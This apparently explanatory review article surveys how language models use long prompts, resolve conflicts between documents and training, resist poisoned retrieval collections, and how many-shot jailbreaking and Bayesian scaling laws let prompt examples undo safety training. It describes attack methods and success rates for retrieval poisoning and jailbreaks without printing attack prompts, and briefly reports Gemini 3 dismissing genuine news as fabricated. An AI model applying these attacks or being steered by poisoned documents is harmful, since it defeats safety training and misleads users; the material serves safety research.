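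Scores varied with the kind of material. Each of the ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks that required applying laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks based on an unfamiliar mathematical system. Models averaged 11.8% in the hardest of the four main categories, which required them to infer a law from data or reason about a simulated environment. Models thus did better when the prompt stated a rule than when they had to discover it. The Kalamang result may differ because translating one sentence requires many grammatical rules, whereas a legal question may depend on a few provisions.

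A model can use part of a document correctly and overlook another part. In one case, the prompt contained the programming manual for a fleet of delivery drones. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous cargo and demanded a function that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use this function, which did not exist, and offered an alternative. But the alternative left out the airspace clearance request that the manual required, and it did not fill in the drone number or the destination. The answer passed two of the four checks it was graded on.

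Dou and colleagues classified the errors, sometimes counting an answer under more than one type. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant parts of the context in 55.3% of its failures, misused them in 61.5% and broke a formatting requirement in 35.3%. Stronger models tended to ignore less of the context, but all ten misused it at about the same rate.

### Near misses

A solving rate of 23.7% does not mean that three-quarters of the answers were useless. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, ran GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort and found that it solved 22.6% of the tasks but passed 76.0% of the checklist items. If every item were an independent test with a 76% chance of success, an answer would pass all the items on a list of average length only about 1% of the time:

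$$0.76^{16.6} \approx 0.01$$

The real figure is much higher because failures cluster in certain answers, but the calculation shows how strict the scoring is. Whether scoring should be this strict depends on the use, because a summary may still be helpful with one omission, but a drone flight needs airspace clearance.

About three-quarters of the answers that failed by a single item broke a local rule about how to answer. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a model is given a long technical document and asked to record anomalies in a stream of events. The document requires the log to contain an exact warning phrase if an event number is missing. An answer that reports the missing number in different words fails, even though it identifies the problem correctly.

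Such requirements are easy to miss because only 23.3% of them could be inferred from the user's question, although 95.5% were traceable to the context. This helps explain why none of the twelve existing methods that Zhong and colleagues tried for finding, organising or checking information improved the solving rate by more than one percentage point. For example, a search for passages about missing events is likely to find the definition of a missing event but may miss the formatting rule in another chapter.

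GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1% when it worked in four steps: it listed the requirements in the context, drafted an answer, checked the draft against the list and fixed what was wrong. A list from a different task lowered the score below its starting point, and a general request to criticise and improve the answer produced no gain, so the improvement depended on listing the task's own requirements.

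*From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a related method, in which a model first turns the context into written instructions for itself. Both methods helped every model on which the researchers tried them:

| Model | Solved without the method | Solved with it | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.6% | 28.1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 25.8% | *From Context to Skills* |
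| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1% | 22.3% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 21.4% | *From Context to Skills* |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.1% | 19.4% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 16.5% | *From Context to Skills* |

The lists that the models wrote for themselves covered 94.4% of the checklist items of this kind. Even with its list, GPT-5.1 failed more than 70% of the tasks, so satisfying a requirement is evidently a separate difficulty from finding it.

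The highest of these scores, 28.1%, dates from July 2026, but the model tested, GPT-5.1, came out in November 2025. Companies have since released considerably stronger models, so the best models at the end of 2026 would probably score higher.

### What happens in longer prompts

Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context* that a model can accept a long input without using it well, and that earlier models failed even to find a "needle in a haystack", a single sentence hidden in a long text.

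How well a model uses information can depend on where it appears in the prompt. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the answer was near the beginning or the end. When it was in the middle of 20 or 30 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than with no documents.

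Irrelevant text can also change a model's answer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one unnecessary sentence to school arithmetic problems, such as one giving the age of a person who had nothing to do with the question. Accuracy fell sharply, though it recovered somewhat when the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information. The models tested are now old, and their exact scores are little evidence of how current models would perform.

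Part of the difficulty may come from the way attention divides its shares. Suppose that one token holds the needed fact and that its match with the query scores *s*, while *n* other tokens each score 0. The share of attention that the useful token receives is:

$$\text{share} = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n}$$

When *s* is 7, the useful token gets about 52% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens but only about 1% among 100,000. To keep half of the attention in the longer prompt, its score would have to rise to about 11.5. Training can produce scores that high, and a real model has many heads and layers, so this calculation gives a reason to expect dilution but doesn't predict how large it will be. Text that resembles the needed fact draws away more attention than random text does because its tokens score above 0.

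Dilution cannot be the whole explanation. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming. They lengthened the prompts and checked that the models could still find and repeat the relevant information. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85%. It fell even when the added text was blank space or the researchers blocked all attention to it. Without distraction or dilution, the remaining difference was the greater distance between the relevant tokens and the beginning or end of the prompt. Models have usually had less training on such distances.

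CL-bench shows a similar decline in realistic tasks. Every model whose trend Dou and colleagues describe solved fewer tasks as the input grew, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell the most, by more than 20% between the shortest inputs and the longest. This is weaker evidence about length itself, because longer contexts may also contain harder problems. The category in which models must infer laws or reason about simulations has the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens, and was also the hardest. Interference also affected Lampinen and colleagues' model as the prompt grew, so for the largest sets they gave it only one-eighth of the documents.

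Newer models still make mistakes on long inputs. According to scores collected by the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from 2026, scored 74.0 on a version of MRCR with eight "needles", in which a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. It scored 58.5 on a Graphwalks task with more than 128,000 tokens, in which the prompt lists the connections in a network and the model must find every point that leads directly to a given one. A simple computer program could do both tasks perfectly. The model made these mistakes even though the prompts contained all the information it needed, but the scores do not show how much of the error is due to length, since they include no short version of the same tasks.

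### What changes when the model is an agent

A person who puts a manual in a prompt has usually chosen it for the task, whereas an agent fills much of its own prompt as it works. An agent that opens a web page to find one price may also receive the navigation menu, advertisements and 40 reviews. Unless the harness removes this extra text, it stays in the prompt for later steps. Long prompts with some irrelevant text are therefore normal for agents.

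An agent must also keep to what it has learned from earlier results. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether agents preserve the terms attached to their observations, which it calls observation contracts. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 77 of 99 trials. GPT-5.2 passed 74 and GPT-5.1 passed 48, although GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5.2 on CL-bench. A model that is better at applying a manual may therefore be worse at handling a sequence of tool results.

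*MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reports results for similar tasks in conversations, where models have to use details from earlier messages, follow earlier instructions, stay consistent with themselves and revise a text over several versions. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 65.67%, and scored 81.96% on the part that tests memory for earlier details. Revising a text was the hardest part for models in general, perhaps because the old versions of a passage remain in the prompt with the current one. Replacing information is easier when a developer swaps one page for another, because the old page is no longer in the prompt.

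Agents that work for days or weeks cannot keep everything in the prompt, so many save notes and read them in later sessions. This reduces the amount of text in the prompt, but the model has to choose what to write down before it is clear what will be needed later. A model that overlooks a formatting rule while reading a manual will probably leave the rule out of its notes, and the rule may then be missing from the prompt in the next session.

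A plain record of earlier work can work at least as well as notes and other forms of memory. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives systems 301 tasks in six sequences and rewards them for using what they learned earlier in a sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with in-context learning ranks first, with an average reward of 0.196. The same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 0.185 and cost about a quarter more to run, although both gained the same amount from experience.

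The material a personal assistant would have to remember is also less orderly than a manual. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* page describes a companion to CL-bench with 405 tasks based on everyday messages, fragmentary notes and records of people's activities. In such material, a correction may come weeks after the original statement, in a different conversation. If an agent saves the original statement but misses the correction, it will start each later session with a mistake in its prompt.

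## What does a model believe when the prompt contradicts its training?

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A model whose training data ends in 2024 would have trouble telling a true report of this event from a false report that they had captured some other president, because both describe something surprising, name real people and places, and conflict with what the model learned in training. To use the true report and reject the false one, the model needs something better than a rule of always or never trusting its prompt.

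CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT denied the raid had happened when the magazine Wired asked about it hours afterward. Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that such claims came from misinformation. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so the difference probably came from the news reports in its prompt.

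Models often lack the knowledge to check claims about events after their training. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked a model to judge 800 false claims about eight such events. For four of the events, including the Paris Olympics, the model reported no reliable basis for judging 55–63% of the claims. The figure was 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum, probably because conspiracy theories about the forum are older than the model. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy fell from 70% on older claims to 49% on claims from after its training.

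### Swapped names and coherent passages

Researchers study knowledge conflicts by giving a model a passage that contradicts its training and recording which answer it gives, and "belief" here means only that answer.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, swapped names. For example, they took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917 and replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If $p_o$ is the share of answers that still give the original name and $p_s$ is the share that give the substitute, the memorization ratio is:

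$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Longpre and colleagues trained versions of T5, a Google model, to answer questions using a passage. They then replaced the correct name in the passage with another and measured how often the models still gave the original name, as a share of answers that matched either one. On questions from the training data, this share rose from under 15% in small versions to at least 50% in the largest, which had 11 billion weights. It was much lower on questions whose answers had not occurred in that data. Answers that matched neither name were common, so a conflict could also make a model produce a third answer.

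A swapped name often leaves clues that something is wrong. A passage may call London the capital of the USA and then mention the Washington Monument. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, therefore had ChatGPT write coherent passages in support of a different answer from the one a model gave on its own. Models that had resisted swapped names usually accepted these passages. When the prompt also contained passages supporting the model's own answer, it kept that answer much more often:

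| Passages for the model's own answer | Passages for another answer | Memorization ratio, ChatGPT | Memorization ratio, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

Xie and colleagues call this preference "confirmation bias". It may be partly reasonable, because two equally good passages that support opposite answers cancel out, leaving the model with only its earlier knowledge. The order of the passages should not matter in that case, but the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept its own answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when that passage came last. A model's own answer may also be wrong. GPT-4 answered about half of the factual questions incorrectly before it was given any passages.

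### Which source is right?

A model that ignored every document would not be misled by false ones, so *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested models both when only the document was right and when only the model's own answer was right. It used 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, and altered the answers in the documents by varying amounts.

| Model | Adopted the document's answer when only the model's own was right | Adopted the document's answer when only the document was right |
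|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus made almost equal use of correct documents, but GPT-4o adopted false answers about twice as often as Claude Opus. A model can therefore resist more false answers without losing the benefit of correct documents.

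Models resisted large errors more easily than small ones. In one example, GPT-4o without a document gave a drug's maximum daily dose as 20 mg, when the correct dose was 30 mg. It accepted a document that said 45 mg but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document said 300 mg. Models also preferred the document less often when they were more confident in their original answer. For every 10-point increase in the probability a model assigned to that answer, its rate of preferring the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Models are therefore most exposed to plausible errors on subjects they know little about.

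### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still differ widely in whether they follow the prompt or their memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models, including the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Larger models tended to rely more on memory. Some smaller models followed the prompt only because they had no stored answer, and several could not name the author of any book in the test.

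Post-training had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of answers from memory by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-trained Ministral-3 models. The reasoning versions of Ministral-3 relied on memory slightly less than the base models did. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question changed the share by up to 95 points, although the false statement stayed the same. A single figure for how much a model relies on its prompt therefore means little unless the wording of the test is reported with it. In all 31 models, though, a coherent passage elaborating the false statement made the false answer more probable.

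These were open models with at most 32 billion weights. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news. The best four answered more than 90% correctly. In a separate comparison without web search, accuracy was only 51–61%. More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or no useful source, while 8.2% came from overriding retrieved evidence with the model's own reasoning or prior beliefs. Disregarding a good document is therefore a relatively minor problem for these chatbots in ordinary use.

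Models had much more trouble when the user's question contained a false claim. When Suzgun and colleagues altered a detail in the question, accuracy fell to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. The test shows that a model can answer well-formed questions accurately and still readily accept false statements, though it did not involve false documents.

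Results on deliberate falsehoods are mixed. The Decoder reported that in tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, the share of prompts that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. The chatbots had begun to draw on the web, including sites that spread disinformation, and Perplexity repeated false information in 46.67% of cases. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a later test by NPR and NewsGuard, in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

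A model's success on such stories may depend on whether a search can find a published correction, which won't exist yet for a new falsehood. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that every model that had at first made errors about a fake Ryanair picture corrected itself after the fact check appeared online.

### Copying competes with recall

When a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, one part of the network copies "London" from the prompt while another recalls "Warsaw" from training. Each adds to the score of its answer. Suppose copying adds 3 to the score of "London" and recall adds 2 to the score of "Warsaw". Counting only these two answers, the probability of "London" is:

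$$P(\text{London}) = \frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^2} \approx 73\%$$

If another component lowers the score of "London" by 2, its probability falls to about 27%, even though the network recalls "Warsaw" no more strongly than before.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) found that a few attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, strongly promoted the false answer in the prompt, while two heads in late layers favoured the true one. Disabling those two reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. But they attended mainly to the false word in the prompt, which suggests that they suppressed copying rather than retrieving the fact.

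*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that such heads, if they suppress copying in general, could also make a model less likely to use a true statement in the prompt. The paper cites an earlier experiment with a Pythia model of 1.4 billion weights, in which strengthening the heads that favoured facts never raised the share of true answers above 20%. In other work that Fouilhé and colleagues review, heads that favoured memory or context switched roles when the conflict changed slightly. Adjusting individual heads is therefore not a dependable way to control which source a model follows.

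Intervening on several layers can have a larger effect. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports that scrambling part of the intermediate vectors in layers 20–23 of Qwen3-8B reduced how often the model followed passages with swapped names from 88% to 37%. The model answered ordinary factual questions almost as well as before, so the damage was mainly to its use of context. But on another set of conflicts, the rate fell only from 98% to 85%. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the two candidate answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network, which fits the finding that these later layers matter.

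### False documents in a collection

A false document can change a model's answer without containing any instructions. In February 2026, a journalist published a blog post falsely claiming that he was the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter. Leading AI systems were repeating the claim within 24 hours, according to The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn*. The systems had little to check the claim against, since their training data probably contained nothing about such a title and a search might find only one source.

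Poisoning is the deliberate insertion of false documents into a searchable collection. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested it on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, giving the model the five passages that a search program ranked highest for each question. With one false passage planted in the collection, the model endorsed the false answer on 35% of questions in one set and 42% in another. These figures come from an AI judge, which separated answers that endorsed a false claim from those that only mentioned it.

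Separating responses that endorse a false answer from those that only mention it changes how effective a defence appears. TrustRAG, a method that filters the passages and resolves conflicts between them, made no difference on the first set to how often the false answer appeared anywhere in the response, which was 60 times out of 100 with or without the defence. But it reduced the share of responses that the judge counted as endorsing the false answer from 35% to 11%. Many of the remaining responses mentioned the false claim to question or reject it.

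Newer models are also vulnerable. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports attack success rates from 47% against GPT-5.3 to 93% against Llama 4. It tested only 15 scenarios and also measured unsafe behaviour, so the rates do not directly measure how often models believe false facts. A false document can have an effect only if it reaches the prompt. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing poisoning methods became much less effective in realistic search systems, which split documents into pieces and rank the results again, but that a new method remained more successful.

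### Checking several sources

Adding more documents to a prompt can reduce the influence of a false one. In ClashEval, GPT-4o replaced its own correct answer with a document's wrong one 58% of the time, but 38% of the time when the prompt included four more related documents. But the extra text also reduced the influence of correct documents. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, Claude Opus adopted the document's answer 90% of the time with one document and 78% with five.

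Models also tend to follow the majority. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), an earlier question-answering model gave the substituted answer 10% of the time when a quarter of the passages contained it and 49% when three-quarters did. This protects a model only if the sources are independent. If each of five independent sources has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that at least three are false is:

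$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{5-k} \approx 6\%$$

If all five copy the same article, the chance is still 20%.

Dahal and Xiong found that some defences weaken when false passages can fill the search results. A detector based on search scores intercepted 59 of 60 successful attacks with one false passage, but none with five. Answering from each passage separately and combining the results also lost much of its benefit. On the first set of questions, the model endorsed the false answer on 71% of those with a clear verdict, compared with 10% under TrustRAG. The simplest defence, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, raised endorsement from 35% to 61% with one false passage. The instruction may have failed to help because it doesn't identify which passage is false, but that doesn't explain why it increased endorsement.

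Weighing sources by reliability avoids giving every document equal weight. Under Bayes' rule, a report counts for more when the source is much likelier to make it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of having happened. If a careful news agency is 1,000 times as likely to report the event when it happened as when it didn't, its report raises the probability to 91%. If an anonymous blog is only ten times as likely to do so, the same report raises it to 9%. These ratios are hard to estimate for an unfamiliar source, particularly one that imitates a reliable one.

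### Faithfulness or scepticism?

Developers can train a model to be faithful to the documents in its prompt or sceptical of them. The case for faithfulness is that people usually supply documents because the model lacks the information or has an outdated version. For example, a company's assistant should state this month's prices even if it learned different ones in training. Faithful answers are also easier to check, since a reader can compare them with the document.

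Training can strengthen this behaviour. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped names to T5's training data, its memorization ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Learning to read the passage also helped when the passage was unaltered, as accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose by about 7 percentage points. But the training rewarded the model for repeating "Taiwan" when the passage was false, and a model trained this way would also repeat errors that strangers add to a collection they can edit.

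Scepticism towards a prompt can be justified because training gives a model real evidence about the world. A model that has learned the usual dose of a drug should notice when a document gives ten times as much. But scepticism can also lead a model to reject the truth. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3, which had no web access at the time, that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (The Hans India, 2025) reports that the model dismissed genuine news articles as fabricated and accused him of trying to trick it. It accepted the date once it could search the web, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. A reader of *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a forum post about similar behaviour, speculated that it might be a side effect of training against prompt injection.

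*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that facts that change over time or are open to dispute are harder to update through the prompt than stable ones. This resistance may do the most harm with changing facts, because those are where a model most needs current documents.

Which policy produces fewer errors depends on how often the documents are right. Wu and colleagues tried a correction that compares GPT-4o's confidence in its answers with and without the document, after adjusting for the different ranges of the two scores. In a test that gave equal weight to both situations, errors from adopting a false document fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of all answers, while errors from keeping a wrong answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Doubling these figures gives the error rate within each situation. If *d* is the share of conflicts in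 which the document is right, the combined rates are:

$$\text{without correction: } 0.04d + 0.61(1-d) \qquad \text{with correction: } 0.17d + 0.21(1-d)$$

The two are equal when *d* is about 0.75. If documents are right in half of all conflicts, the correction reduces these errors from about 33% to 19%. If documents are right in 90% of conflicts, the correction raises the errors from about 10% to 17%. A company that maintains its own manuals therefore has good reason to prefer faithfulness, while scepticism makes more sense for a system that searches the open web for disputed claims.

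An application's instructions can change how much a model relies on a document over its training. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 relied less on the document when the prompt asked for reasonable judgement than when it demanded strict adherence. But either instruction applies to good and bad documents alike. A model may have no stored facts about events after its training, so its main evidence is the reliability of the source and whether independent sources agree.

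## Can examples in a prompt undo what safety training taught?

A language model that has only been pre-trained will continue almost any kind of text, including insults and instructions for causing harm. Post-training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, but the ability to write harmful answers may remain in the weights. If post-training only makes these answers very improbable, the Bayesian account predicts that enough demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour in the prompt will bring it back. A prompt that makes the model do what post-training taught it to refuse is called a jailbreak.

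If each example in the prompt is four times as likely under the unwanted behaviour as under the trained one, ten examples bring odds of a million to one against it to about even, and fifteen do the same for a billion to one. Five more examples are therefore enough to cancel a thousandfold improvement in training. If each example is only 1.2 times as likely under the unwanted behaviour, many more are needed:

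| Odds against the behaviour at the start | Examples to reach even odds, at 4 times as likely | At 1.2 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand to one | 5 | 38 |
| A million to one | 10 | 76 |
| A billion to one | 15 | 114 |

If the ratio is exactly 1, the examples carry no evidence and have no effect, however many there are. Safety training can therefore protect a model either by making the behaviour less probable at the start, which only delays its return, or by weakening the effect of each example.

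### A theorem and what it assumes

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this prediction into a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, $P_-$, and a well-behaved one, $P_+$:

$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+$$

The weight *w* is the bad component's share before the model reads a prompt. By Bayes' rule, text that is more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ raises that share. When the text comes from the bad component, each further sentence on average raises the log-odds of that component by more than $\beta$.

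The theorem holds that if *w* is above zero, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad component. To come within $\varepsilon$ on a scale of behaviour from −1 to 1, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

The first term repeats the earlier odds calculation. When *w* is one in a million and $\beta$ is $\ln 4$, it equals about ten sentences. The other terms give the additional length needed to go from even odds to near certainty. The required prompt length grows only logarithmically as *w* shrinks.

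The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about the mixture. For example, a model that ignores its prompt and has an independent 1% chance of making each sentence bad can always write a bad sentence, but no prompt can make one more likely. This model does not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because its chance of writing ten bad sentences in a row is $10^{-20}$ and keeps shrinking as the text gets longer. If a model had a bad component with weight *w* that never wrote a good sentence, its chance of writing only bad sentences would be at least *w*, however long the text. The theorem therefore applies to a model with a small chance of behaving badly throughout, but not to one that makes occasional independent mistakes. It also need not hold if the model can disregard part of its prompt or return to its trained behaviour halfway through.

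Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components of a real model, so they instead used a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. The original model's behaviour approached the copy's after it had read about three sentences of the copy's text, close to what the theory predicted. But the theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes, and a model would still be protected if the required prompt did not fit in its context window.

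In the same experiments, $\beta$ was about five times as high in the safety-trained model as in a model without such training. Safety training might therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out. If it reduced *w* from one in a thousand to one in a billion while raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5, the first term of the formula would fall from about seven sentences to four. Wolf and colleagues left this as a conjecture, and later measurements of learning curves do not show it.

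### Learning curves for unwanted behaviour

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) measured how the probability of harmful answers rises with the number of examples in the prompt. It tested models from 2023, including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect on several kinds of unwanted behaviour, but 256 produced the behaviour consistently. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to produce unwanted answers from all five models compared.

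The average negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful answer followed a power law in the number of examples, *n*:

$$-\log P = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

*C* sets how improbable the answer is at the start, and Anil and colleagues call it the intercept. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the model learns from the examples. *K* is a floor that remains however many examples there are, so a large *K* would keep harmful answers rare permanently. The following invented values, with *K* at zero, show why it matters which number training changes:

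| Examples | Untrained: *C* = 10, α = 0.5 | Higher intercept: *C* = 20, α = 0.5 | Lower exponent: *C* = 10, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | Less than 0.001% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 64 | 29% | 8% | 3% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% | 17% |

Doubling the intercept protects much better against a single example, but using four times as many examples cancels the gain. Halving the exponent makes no difference at one example, but at 1,024 examples it protects better than doubling the intercept.

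Anil and colleagues found that standard safety training mainly raised the intercept and left the exponent about the same. This was true of both supervised training, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards them. They then trained models to answer well after up to ten bad examples and tested them with up to 30. Again, only the intercept changed appreciably, while the exponent and the floor *K* stayed about the same. They suggested that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a model with a short context window, because the number of examples needed grows so quickly.

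The exponent was often larger in larger models. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same probability of a harmful answer.

Performance on harmless tasks, such as answering general-knowledge questions and solving logic problems, also followed power laws. This is some evidence that language models learn useful and unwanted tasks through the same mechanism. Anil and colleagues also showed that two simplified models of induction heads produce such curves. But different processes can produce a power law, so similar curves do not establish a shared mechanism.

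The curves also differ from the simple odds calculation. If each example multiplied the odds by four, the chance of the unwanted behaviour would rise from 6% to 94% after four examples. The measured change took tens or hundreds of examples, which suggests that later examples count for less than earlier ones.

### Which part of the curve did training change?

The intercept and exponent of a power law have no direct meaning in terms of what a model has learned. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a different curve from Bayes' rule, in which each term does have one. With two possible tasks, the probability of the next example after *n* earlier ones is:

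$$p_n = \frac{\rho_+ P_+^{\,\kappa n+1} + \rho_- P_-^{\,\kappa n+1}}{\rho_+ P_+^{\,\kappa n} + \rho_- P_-^{\,\kappa n}}$$

Here $\rho_+$ is the prior probability of the task that the examples demonstrate, and $\rho_-$ is the prior probability of the alternative. $P_+$ and $P_-$ now stand for the probability of a single example under each of these tasks. The efficiency, $\kappa$, measures how much each example counts, with 1 meaning a full Bayesian update.

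Suppose the demonstrated task has a prior of one in a million, and an example has a probability of 0.8 under it and 0.2 under the alternative. With $\kappa$ at 1, the model gives the two tasks equal probability after ten examples. With $\kappa$ at 0.1, this takes 100. In both cases, the probability of the next example then approaches 0.8. Training that lowers $\rho_+$ increases the number of examples needed to reach a given probability, while training that lowers $P_+$ also lowers the limit.

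Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian law on small transformers trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial text. When they fitted it to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest, its average error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law. The two laws did about equally well when fitted to whole curves. On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the Bayesian law's average error was 0.163 and the power law's was 0.168, and most differences between the laws they compared were not statistically significant. They concluded that the behaviour of real models is compatible with Bayesian inference, but did not claim to have shown that the models perform it.

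They then compared Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has only pre-training, with the Instruct version, which also has post-training. According to the fitted law, Instruct started with a lower prior for harmful behaviour. But post-training had not made the behaviour harder to learn from examples, since the posterior for it still levelled off at a high value in both versions as examples accumulated.

This agrees with Anil and colleagues' finding about the intercept, which came from a different law and a different model. But it is inferred from one pair of models, using a law that fits real models no better than the alternatives. The unfitted probabilities are also slightly less clear, because Instruct generally learned better from examples than Base did, except on the harmful requests. Post-training may therefore have had some further effect on those requests.

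Experiments on the small transformers show that training can change more than the prior. Arora and colleagues took models that had learned five tasks equally well and trained them further to favour one. A small amount of supervised training changed the priors strongly but hardly changed what the models knew about each task. Larger models needed more training before examples could no longer bring back the other four tasks. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, also changed what the models knew about the tasks, but it damaged the favoured task along with the others.

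### Sudden changes in behaviour

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined the Bayesian account with the diminishing value of later examples. They also varied a second influence, activation steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a model's intermediate calculations to encourage or discourage a behaviour. They computed the vector as the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Their formula for the odds of the demonstrated behaviour after *N* examples is:

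$$\ln(\text{odds}) = b + g\,N^{1-\delta} + a\,m$$

The starting value *b* is the logarithm of the prior odds, *g* is the strength of the evidence, and $\delta$ sets how quickly further examples lose value. The strength of the steering vector is *m*, and *a* converts it into a change in the odds. Examples therefore add evidence, while steering has the same effect as changing the prior.

If $\delta$ is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples. Overcoming odds of a million to one then takes 100 examples instead of the ten in the simple calculation, and overcoming odds of a billion to one takes about 225 instead of 15. Steering that makes the odds 16 times worse raises the 100 examples to 144, and steering by the same amount in the other direction lowers them to 64.

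Converting these odds to probabilities gives an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve. As examples are added, the behaviour stays rare for a long time, becomes common over a fairly short range around even odds, and then levels off. A safety test that stops just before this range could miss the problem.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using yes-or-no questions about five personality traits and outlooks, such as narcissism and moral nihilism. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. The predicted numbers of examples needed to reach even odds correlated with the measured numbers at 0.97. The curves were similar when the examples taught the model a harmless behaviour, switching the labels in a sentiment task.

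These results let researchers predict the return of a suppressed behaviour, at least for simple questions and models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They are weaker evidence that the models perform Bayesian inference, since a formula with four adjustable numbers can fit many smooth curves. The formula also describes averages over many prompts and fails when the steering is very strong. In another small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

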